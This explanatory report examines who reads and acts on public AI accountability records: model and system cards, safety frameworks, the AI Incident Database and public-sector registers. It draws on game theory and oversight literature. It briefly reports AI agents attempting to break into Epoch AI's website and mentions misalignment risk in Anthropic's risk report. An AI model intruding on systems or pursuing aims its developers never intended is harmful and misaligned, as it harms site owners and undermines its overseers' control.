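# Who Monitors Public AI Accountability Records

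## What the public records are and what monitoring them takes

AI accountability records are documents, logs and databases that AI companies and public bodies publish so that outsiders can check how an AI system, or the company behind it, behaves. Most of the formats are recent. Researchers proposed the model card in 2019, and the first company safety frameworks date from 2023. As with food labels and company accounts, the hope is that makers will take more care if they expect others to look. This depends on watchers, meaning any people, organisations or programs outside the publisher that read the records to find problems. The rules for publishing a record usually leave open who the watcher will be and who will pay for the work.

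### The records

An incident database is a searchable collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs a well-known one, the AI Incident Database, with the help of reports from the public. No law requires AI companies to contribute to it.

A model card is a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Many developers write that they follow the headings Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested in 2019, but the results differ a great deal. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, gives a telling pair. In the card for its language model LLaMA, in March 2023, Meta broke the training data down by source: 67% from a filtered web crawl called CCNet, 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub, and so on. For LLaMA 2, a few months later, Meta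 disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Both cards were voluntary, so Meta could put in as much or as little as it liked. (The EU has since obliged makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.)

The system card is the longer report an AI company publishes with a major model, covering tests, risks and safeguards. Meta used the term more narrowly in 2022, for an account of how several models work together on one task. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other large developers took up the practice. Several studies have since measured how complete these cards are. A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and for what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when no law required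 it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and a report with each new frontier model.

A change log is a publisher's own dated list of changes to a document or system. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic voluntarily began posting dated versions of its system prompts, the standing instructions that its Claude apps give the model before a user types anything. Published audits are more often required by law. New York City requires employers who screen job candidates with certain automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary of the results. The duty falls on the employer, who may know very little about how the tool works.

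Governments also keep registers of the AI they use, and these too have little legal backing. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 of which used AI somewhere in government. Three of them had a mandatory register of uses, and ten more had one that agencies could choose to contribute to.

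### From publication to response

For a record to change anything, someone has to learn that it exists, read it, compare it with an earlier version or with a promise, judge whether a difference matters, tell a person with power over the publisher, and get a response. This process is more fragile than it may seem, because it fails if any step is missed.

Suppose a company called Tarn AI promises in its safety framework to test every model for help with biological weapons "before release". In March it replaces the file on its website with a new one, changing the wording to "before general release". Tarn can now give an untested model to selected business partners for months. It doesn't announce the change, and for five weeks nobody outside the company knows there is a new file. Then a journalist finds it and reads it carefully, but she has never seen the old version, and the sentence seems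 sensible to her. A student who saved the old version runs a diff, a line-by-line comparison that marks what someone has added, removed or altered. It marks 140 lines, nearly all of them punctuation and renumbering, and he notices the extra word but takes it for tidying. A retired biosecurity official immediately sees what the new wording permits and writes about it on a blog with sixty readers. One of them forwards the post to a state official, whose office has no authority over releases to partners. The official sends Tarn a polite letter anyway. Tarn doesn't answer, and the partners keep using the untested model.

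Several of these people did their part well, but it made no difference. If each of the six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed about 26% of the time.

Government registers show that monitoring can fail while people are still finding and reading the records, before they judge anything. The Dutch national register held 1,507 records when Das and Guha compared it with a European inventory that listed 168 Dutch ones. They could confirm only nine systems as present in both, though they will have missed some matches because the two sources name and group systems differently. Someone who reads only one list may therefore miss most of the systems on the other. Readers also have to work out why information is missing, since the register may have no field for it or the agency may have left the field blank. Across the 8,368 records that Das and Guha collected, covering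 72 countries, only the US inventory had a field for how a person can appeal against a decision, and agencies often left it blank. On average, they completed 54.9% of the fields in that inventory. Argentina's register was 100% complete, but it asked for only five of the 23 kinds of information that the researchers looked for.

Differences are even harder to judge when publishers follow no common format. In the LLaMA case, an outsider could see that Meta had withdrawn detail, but not why. NTIA says more generally that such uneven documents make it hard for readers to tell whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it, and whether a difference reflects a decision by executives or a feature of the system.

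### Why too few people read

A person who works through a long system card spends evenings on it. If she finds a dangerous gap and the company closes it, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people who read none of the card. Each potential reader therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave this situation its standard model. In the game that Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described, one volunteer is enough to produce a benefit for the whole group, and only those who volunteer bear a cost. Let *b* be what each of *n* potential readers gains if somebody reads the record, and *c* what reading costs the person who does it, with *c* smaller than *b*. If nobody reads, everyone gets nothing. A person who reads is sure of *b* − *c*. A person who holds back gets *b*, unless all *n* − 1 others hold back as well. Call the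 chance that any one person holds back *q*. Holding back is then worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same *q* and nobody can do better by changing, the two choices must be worth the same. That gives

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)),

and the chance that all *n* people hold back is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose the effort of reading is half the benefit it brings each person, so that *c*/*b* = 0.5. With two potential readers, each reads half the time, and the record goes unread with probability 25%. With ten, each reads only about 7% of the time, and the probability that nobody reads it rises to about 46%. As *n* grows, the exponent falls towards 1, so this probability approaches *c*/*b* but never passes it. If the effort were a tenth of the benefit, the record would go unread at most 10% of the time, however many potential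 readers it had. On this model, a tool that makes records easier to read would help much more than a campaign to bring in more readers.

The model makes the strict assumptions that readers are identical, that they decide without consulting each other, that nobody pays them, and that one reading always suffices. Changing any of the first three changes the result. Readers who can talk may agree to take turns, which is also an equilibrium and a better one. A salary that covers *c* removes the dilemma for whoever receives it. People are also somewhat more willing to volunteer than the theory predicts. Diekmann's *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993) reports an experiment in which students at the University of Mannheim played for small sums with *c*/*b* at 0.5. In pairs, 39% did not volunteer, compared with a predicted 50%. In groups of five, 72% did not, compared with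 a predicted 84%. If the choices were independent, nobody would have volunteered in about 19% of the groups of five, instead of the predicted 42%.

Real watchers rarely have equal stakes, and when stakes differ, the equilibrium formula gives an odd answer. Each player's chance of holding back has to leave the other player indifferent between acting and not acting, so it depends on the other's costs, and the player with the lower cost acts less. In Diekmann's example of three bystanders at a lake, only one of whom can swim, the formula predicts that the non-swimmers will jump in. His students behaved differently. In pairs where one player's cost was 10 and the other's 50, for a benefit of 100, the low-cost player held back 5% of the time and the high-cost player 81%. Both seem to have understood who was expected to act. The pattern was much less clear in groups of five, where a player with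 a cost of 40, against 50 for the rest, held back 70% of the time, hardly less than in a group of equals. So a reader with much more at stake than anyone else may well act, but it probably helps if the difference is large and everyone can see it.

Some people also like to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) use this preference to explain Wikipedia and Linux, which the volunteer's dilemma would seem to rule out. They gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus and let those who received it volunteer to share with the one who didn't. When helping cost $1, 22% volunteered at the first possible instant, and 36% did when the experimenters promised to name the donor publicly. When it cost $4, the shares were 15% and 19%. These results are encouraging for records that a hobbyist can check in a few minutes, but less so for those that take specialist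 knowledge and a week of work, since eagerness fell as the cost rose and public credit did less to raise it.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

An authority can assign its own staff to read the records instead of waiting for volunteers. Political scientists call these two approaches police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress controls government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, an official body looks for violations on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives outsiders the access and procedures they need to complain, then waits for them to do so. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress may still be in control even when it seems to inspect very little, because interest groups and constituents will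 complain about violations, and agencies know this.

Publishing an AI record without assigning anyone to check it is a form of fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, and their reports are not necessarily credible. Drawing on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, she says a report can be credible if the informant has gone to real expense to make it, would risk their reputation by lying, or is known to share the official's goals. She argues that shared goals are rare in regulation because the organised groups on either side usually hold more extreme views than legislators do. If a group that has always wanted stricter AI rules raises an alarm, the official has to read the record to judge properly whether it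 shows a problem or the alarm just reflects the group's views. Fire-alarm oversight was supposed to save officials that work.

Patrols avoid the problem but need staff, and politicians get little credit for paying for them. Kamarck (2016), in *Congressional Oversight*, counts about 7,200 people in the offices of members of Congress, more than half of them in district offices dealing with constituents, compared with 2.7 million federal civilian employees and 1.5 million military personnel. House oversight hearings, not counting those on appropriations, fell from 782 in the first six months of 1983 to 287 in the same months of 1997, with a similar drop in the Senate. Kamarck uses "fire alarm" more loosely than those who coined it, to mean the scramble after a scandal reaches the headlines, which is what fire-alarm oversight becomes when nobody is watching early enough to complain.

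### When readers have their own reasons

Putting information in front of people who need it for a decision they are already making avoids the volunteer's dilemma without relying on enthusiasts or inspectors. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examined eight American disclosure laws and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes "embedded" in the routines of both the organisations that disclose and the people who use the information. It describes an action cycle in which a law compels an organisation to publish, users notice the information and change their behaviour in response, and the organisation notices their reaction and changes its conduct. Users take in new facts only if the facts are useful for their own goals, arrive at the right time and place, and are easy to understand.

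Mortgage lending is their clearest relevant success. Since 1975 US banks have had to disclose their home loans, and since a 1989 reform the data has been detailed enough to show discrimination. Advocacy groups used it to build cases against particular banks and to bargain with them. Regulators used it when banks asked permission to merge, and researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. A regulator reviewing a merger is not a volunteer in the sense of Diekmann's game, because reading the figures is part of the job. The bank has to take the result seriously because it needs the regulator's approval.

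States such as New York and Pennsylvania published hospital report cards so that patients could avoid dangerous hospitals, but few patients knew about them. Most kept asking their doctors, family and friends, and many had no real choice of hospital anyway. Home buyers almost entirely ignored disclosures of toxic emissions, but environmental regulators, who had wanted such figures for years, used them immediately.

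Fung and colleagues drew their theory from the same eight cases they use to illustrate it, so the cases are not an independent test. They also study only laws that compel disclosure in a comparable format at regular intervals, and a voluntary model card meets none of those conditions. In *Targeting Transparency* (2013), a later statement of the argument, Weil, Graham and Fung give more weight to third parties who turn complex disclosures into something people can use, and warn that these intermediaries may have their own agendas.

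A publisher may change its behaviour before anyone reads its records. Some chemical companies promised large cuts in emissions nearly a year before their first figures came out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), which draws on interviews with mutual fund professionals, argues that drafting and updating accurate disclosures brings in lawyers and internal routines that protect even investors who never open the documents. If the same holds for AI companies, a system card could do some good even if nobody reads it. But the interviewees were describing their own profession, and they work under a securities regulator that can punish a fund for a false statement. A developer who writes a voluntary model card has much less reason to expect that anyone will check it.

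## The AI Incident Database: who fills it, who uses it and who pays

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started a spreadsheet of AI failures in 2018. Aviation had long kept records of its accidents, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes with AI because nobody had built a similar record of AI failures. The spreadsheet became the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. By mid-November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1828. Unlike system cards, which companies write themselves, the database is compiled by outsiders from public information, so its editors are monitors themselves. It is much harder to establish whether anyone uses their work to hold a company to account.

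### From a court filing to Incident 1558

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion reportedly contained legal errors generated by AI, and it became Incident 1558. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses it as a running example, so readers can follow how an entry is made.

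Anyone can submit a source, such as a news story or a court document, by filling in a form with its address, title, author, date and full text. The database calls each source a report. An editor then searches for an existing entry on the same event, because a second article or a later lawsuit is normally added to that entry. If there is none, the editor applies five tests: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, some harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An invented citation in a private draft would usually fail the test of harm, but the event qualifies once a firm files the citation with a court, because other people then have to deal with it.

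The editor next writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and enters the date of the filing, not of the first article about it. The editor tags Sullivan & Cromwell as the deployer and adds the general tag "law firms" so that people can find similar cases. The parties to the bankruptcy case are tagged as those harmed. If the lawyers haven't disclosed which AI tool they used, editors aren't allowed to guess its maker from, for example, the firm's list of clients. The published title includes the word "reportedly" because the editors record public allegations and don't rule on whether each one is true.

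*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists Incident 1558 among 148 entries new between May and July 2026, so it took between three weeks and four months to appear. Other entries in that batch took years, including one on a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023 and one on a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. In every case, someone else had found the problem and published something about it before the editors began work on the entry.

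Researchers outside the editorial team then sort the entries by type of harm or cause. This work used to be manual and never covered more than part of the collection. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the entries instead. To check how reliable the results were, the researchers had two experts rate ten incidents independently. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was low, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

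### What counts as one incident

The editors' own study of the first 750 or so incidents shows how much the five tests leave to judgment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated, then describes cases that fit the definition badly.

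Some events have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since some families lost children to foster care. The editors could have recorded a separate incident for every family, but they have a single entry, Incident 101. In a simple tally, it counts the same as a chatbot's offensive translation.

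A chatbot with millions of users may harm thousands of people in nearly the same way, even if it rarely gives a harmful answer. Editors can record a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, causes and harm are all similar, but reports of car crashes often lack the technical detail needed to judge this. For an organised disinformation campaign, editors may create an entry for the whole campaign and others for particular episodes within it.

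Harm may also be visible only across a whole population. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer was clearly harmed, though many people would say society was. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but admit that these are probably the hardest to analyse and compare.

Some facts are also known only inside the company, such as which version of a model was running, and others are known to nobody because the logs were incomplete or someone destroyed them. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report.

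All this makes the number of entries a poor measure of how much harm AI is causing. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated videos around an election there led him to search the local press and work backwards. Before he looked, a reader of the database would have thought Kosovo had hardly any such problems.

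The definition also excludes much of what other accountability records track. A company that weakens a promise in its safety framework, or leaves a test out of a system card, has not yet caused a harmful event. Tarn AI, the invented company from the previous section, could release its untested model to partners without qualifying for an entry unless the release led to harm. Editors have a separate category, the "issue", for hazards that have not yet led to harm, but a page missing from a company's document would fit even that category awkwardly.

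### One editor does about half the work

The founders meant many organisations to fill the database together, and the name Responsible AI Collaborative reflects that. Its list of contributors credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters come next with 156, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, has 93. Atherton also accounts for 3,336 reports. The total number of reports appears in the title of a talk given at a US government workshop in May, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), so about half the archive came in through Atherton, who has a doctorate in English and also teaches at Georgetown University. The only other incident editor on the list is McGregor, who runs the organisation.

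This is roughly what one would expect from the volunteer's dilemma when practice has made the work much easier for one participant. The arrangement is efficient, and new entries have risen from 108 in the three months to January 2026, by Atherton's count, to 148 in the three months to July. But it is also fragile, because if he left, the database would probably lose most of its ability to find cases, however many people were still reading it.

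### What the traffic figures can show

Demand for the database looks healthy. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports more than 5,000 incident reports and over 400,000 active users in 2025, none attracted by paid advertising. In November 2025 the site sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database. The following month, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped.

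McGregor attributes the surge to "users (and agents?)", and agents are a plausible cause. Even if all 400,000 of the year's users had visited in November, each would have had to load data equal to a fifth of the database, or about 1,000 reports. The comparison is inflated because web pages carry images and code that a plain download doesn't, but people reading one entry at a time are unlikely to have produced all the traffic. Programs that copy whole websites for search engines or AI training would easily produce that much, but copying entries to train a model doesn't involve checking them for misconduct.

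People who visit the database may not be trying to hold anyone to account. Its own list of current users includes engineers, product developers, researchers, public relations managers and the general public. A teacher may want an example for a class, and a public relations manager may want to know whether her employer is in it. McGregor notes that when someone searches Google for the site's address, the whole first page of results consists of companies that have bought advertisements against it. Those companies evidently see people looking for the database as potential customers. None of this evidence shows how many readers took an entry to a company, a regulator or a court and asked for something to change.

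### Sponsors with something to sell

The database has had several sources of money. The AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) announced a fivefold increase in funding and advertised jobs at market wages. Its *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. Several engineers who maintain the software work for that institute. By January 2026 McGregor was asking publicly for donations and sponsors to cover rising costs.

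He would prefer funding from the governance, risk and compliance industry, the firms that sell software and advice to help other companies manage risks and follow rules. He doesn't think philanthropic money is well suited to maintaining existing projects, though he invites foundations to tell him he is wrong. He is probably right in most cases, because a foundation can announce that it created a new database but has little to announce after paying for a ninth year of hosting and data entry. But much of an incident database's value comes from those later years, since people can't tell from a record with gaps whether a problem has come back.

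The plan began as a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells an AI governance platform. Sponsors receive early and guaranteed access to the data, joint branding opportunities, and "direct input into the development of the database". According to *Trustible Leads Inaugural Sponsor Cohort for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Trustible may also use the database's content in its own product, and the two organisations will do research together.

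Compliance firms earn more when executives worry about AI incidents, so they have reason to want a broad definition of an incident and to favour the kinds of event that their products claim to prevent. But their customers use AI, and any of them could appear in the database as the deployer of a harmful system. McGregor does not say whether a sponsor's "direct input" extends to decisions about individual entries. The editors publish their rules and anyone can download the full dataset, so an outsider could check whether a sponsor's customers were getting gentler treatment, though this would be another unpaid monitoring job.

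Sponsorship by compliance firms seems a reasonable way to keep the database running, provided the editors state publicly that sponsors have no say over what goes in, which would be easy to do. Money from AI developers would create a more direct conflict of interest, charging for access would shut out the students and journalists who use the database now, and donations have evidently not been enough.

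McGregor called the January post the first part of a series. By mid-August 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog had no second part, but it did have an account of how Trustible had used the data. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how the company warns clients about past incidents that resemble their own plans. Searching by product name works badly because people use the same chatbot for hundreds of unrelated purposes. Trustible therefore has a language model write a short statement of what each system in the database was meant to do, as someone might have written it before anything went wrong. It does the same for each client's planned use, then compares the statements by meaning. A client planning a tool that suggests code to its programmers would see an incident in which another company's tool had produced unlicensed code.

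This is close to the embedding that Fung and colleagues found in successful disclosure laws, because the information reaches people while they are deciding whether to use a system. The article gives no figures on whether clients changed their plans. Its first author, Kornilova, is Trustible's director of machine learning, but the article states that Trustible did not pay for the post and that the database accepts no paid articles.

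### Software and volunteers elsewhere

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation funded by its member countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to do most of the editorial work. The monitor takes news articles from Event Registry, a commercial service, and processes them on Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database.

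Much of the difference comes from what the monitor accepts. One result was a news story in which China's minister of state security warned about threats from AI. Another was about export controls on Nvidia's chips. The OECD's software labelled it a "hazard" and generated the explanation that no harm had occurred but that people might get round the controls and misuse the chips. Atherton and McGregor's guide excludes forecasts and speculation unless they concern an actual event. The OECD's method can cover far more news than two editors can, and its funding doesn't depend on compliance firms, but a reader looking for a particular company's failures has much more to sort through.

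AIAAIC, short for the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, is closer to the AI Incident Database. It asks the public for submissions and filters them before publishing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, writes in its *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* that AI incident databases in general rely mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and inconsistent donations. It also points out that AIAAIC, the OECD and the AI Incident Database each define and classify incidents differently, so nobody can simply add their figures together or use one to check another.

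### Little evidence that entries change anything

Incidents often lead to action, but usually before the database has an entry on them. On November 9, 2026, a self-driving bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka struck a stone wall on its first day of service. The city suspended the service that day and published a notice, which became the source for Incident 1825. When a fake video showed a Slovenian surgeon endorsing a supposed parasite remedy, the country's medical chamber reported it to the police and two regulators. Incident 1819 is based on the database's copy of the chamber's statement about those reports. Editors can attach such responses to an entry, but a response to the event does not show that anyone read the entry.

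The database has most clearly influenced language and standards. McGregor, its founder, writes that it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents, and that this framework prompted work at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO. Journalists use the data too. The Guardian drew on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale", and MIT's classifications of the entries have appeared in Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report. None of these effects involves a particular company having to answer for a particular failure.

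There is very little evidence that entries in the database have led anyone to change a product, cancel a purchase or make a new rule. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* invites people to describe how they have used each tool it lists, and as of December 2025 nobody had done so for the AI Incident Database. This is only weak evidence that the database has no such effects, since few people fill in such forms, and a company that dropped a risky plan after reading about someone else's incident would have no reason to announce it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) draw on the research literature and consider it uncertain that databases alone can do more for accountability than raise public awareness.

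### What never becomes public

The editors also look beyond the press. In mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page showed a source for each of its five newest entries. One was a news story, and the others were notices from a city government, a medical school, a medical association and the research group Epoch AI, which described attempts by AI agents to break into its website. But editors can only find accounts that somebody has published. Kornilova and colleagues accept that coverage leans towards events that attracted media or academic attention, and that a search with no match therefore doesn't show that a use is safe.

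The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Bystanders can film a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, but a job applicant whom a program rejects unfairly may never learn that a program was involved. If an engineer stops a dangerous error minutes before release, only the company knows, even though such near misses can be the most useful cases to study.

Companies have strong reasons to keep internal incident reports to themselves. A frank report on how a product hurt someone could help that person's lawyer, and a court may order the company to hand it over. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He concedes that after eight years, the network of companies and governments sharing incident data "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

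This is the main argument for making reports compulsory. In a 2024 study summarised in CSET's explainer, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase propose a hybrid system for the United States. The law would require companies to report certain incidents, while other organisations and members of the public could report voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate serious cases, much as accident investigators do in transport. Dixon and Frase warn that voluntary systems in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Frase is on the AI Incident Database's board, so she knows its limits well. Their proposal would keep the fire-alarm oversight described in the previous section and add patrol oversight with the power to ask for the logs.

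Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied, including aviation, dams and pesticides, had reporting systems besides independent databases. As of November 2025, they counted four jurisdictions that required incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI: China, South Korea, the European Union and California, where developers report to the state's emergency office. The EU's requirement had not yet taken effect. McGregor objects that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody has yet built a way to collect and share such reports on a large scale. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would prepare for federal reporting. McGregor expects a hard fight over any official collection that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits, and advises governments to start with security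 incidents, on which companies are used to cooperating. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he also says companies have a reason to want official figures, because without them the public will blame the whole industry for the harm done by its least responsible member.

Requiring reports could also make them less candid. Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant both to help an industry learn and to punish wrongdoing, because people tend not to report honestly when they expect to be fined for it. American aviation separates these purposes. Airline staff can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps the power to punish. McGregor wants AI to have the same blameless culture, which would probably give the database better information about why systems fail.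 Holding a particular company responsible would still require a regulator able to demand the facts and act on them.

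## System cards from AI companies: who reads them and what readers have found

The editors of the AI Incident Database start from somebody's account of what went wrong, while a reader of a system card usually has only the company's own account and has to find the problem in it. The documents are also long. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. Anthropic also issues risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models over a period of months, and the August 2026 report has 186 pages. A few outsiders read these documents closely and have found problems, sometimes within a day. But one of the most important findings of 2026 came from evaluators who could see what Anthropic had left out of the published text.

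### The first few days

On June 10, 2026, a day after the Fable 5 card came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) shared a passage that another reader, Jonathon Ready, had picked out. In it, Anthropic said that it was limiting Fable's help with building advanced language models because recent models could speed up their own development, and that users would not notice the limits. Willison also quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who accused Anthropic of planning to sabotage other people's research.

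On June 11 Anthropic added a change log to its *System Card* (2026). Alongside corrections to figure labels and American spelling, Anthropic noted that the previous text had described the "initial version" of these safeguards, so they had changed in some way within two days. The timing suggests that the complaints had an effect, though Anthropic may have planned the change anyway.

Readers responded to the August risk report just as quickly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's blog post published the next day, pointed out that two of the four kinds of risk had worsened since February, though Anthropic rated neither above "low". Most news coverage led with one of these, misalignment, the risk that a model might pursue aims its developers never intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most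 serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had failed to screen its contractors' conversations with the filters meant to stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon.

Anthropic had not noticed the gap for most of that time, so no outsider could have caught it by reading earlier documents. After the company disclosed it, the journalist contributed by judging which of the 186 pages mattered. The student in the Tarn AI example failed at this step because he saw the extra word but assumed it only tidied the wording.

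Other disclosures get almost no comment. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan was surprised at how little discussion followed when a company reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer measure how much better the next one is. The disclosure matters more than most of what a system card contains, but readers need some background to see why.

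### A regular reader

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI that readers can support with paid subscriptions, has reviewed so many system cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each. His November 11 review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers the section on Anthropic's training methods in one sentence because it hardly differs from earlier versions. This leaves him time for the decisions that matter most, about whether the model has crossed one of the risk thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework.

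For biology, Anthropic had asked teams to work on difficult scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have counted. This is a serious gap, because readers can't check whether the decision followed from the result unless the number was fixed in advance. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

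He rejected Anthropic's decision on a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, because METR had just published evidence against it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models.

Reading mainly for changes is probably the only way one person can keep up, but a mistake repeated from an earlier card will not show up as a change. Anthropic's periodic risk reports also give Mowshowitz another very long document to read every few months. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. He notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

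AI companies pay attention to some of their critics. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length to criticism from Nathan Calvin, who does investigative work on AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei concedes that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. Very few people scrutinise AI companies for a living, and Amodei says the public benefits from having people who do.

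### Scoring companies against a checklist

Academic scorers ask the same questions of every company, so their results are easier to compare than reviews by commentators, who write about what strikes them. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect them from theft and report on their abilities and safety. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

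In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. They accepted only evidence the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents their manual search had missed. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

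A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have acted. A company with excellent defences against theft may not want to describe them, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores are therefore a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of how companies behave. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that companies report within about six months on what they have done about each commitment. Their results appeared two years after the first companies signed, when the evidence was more than seven months old.

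Two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use the model. The average score in the third edition, published in December 2025, was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The large American developers that led the White House ranking were in the middle of this one.

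Other projects grade the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade the leading companies on safety, and the highest grade in July 2025 was a C+. AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophes. It was largely one person's work, and such a scorecard goes out of date within months unless its author keeps reading what the companies publish.

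### The report that Google had not published

A missing system card may be the easiest fault for readers to find. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card or any other safety report, although it had signed the White House commitments, including the one on public reporting. The news site TechCrunch reported the omission on April 3. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the site that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available.

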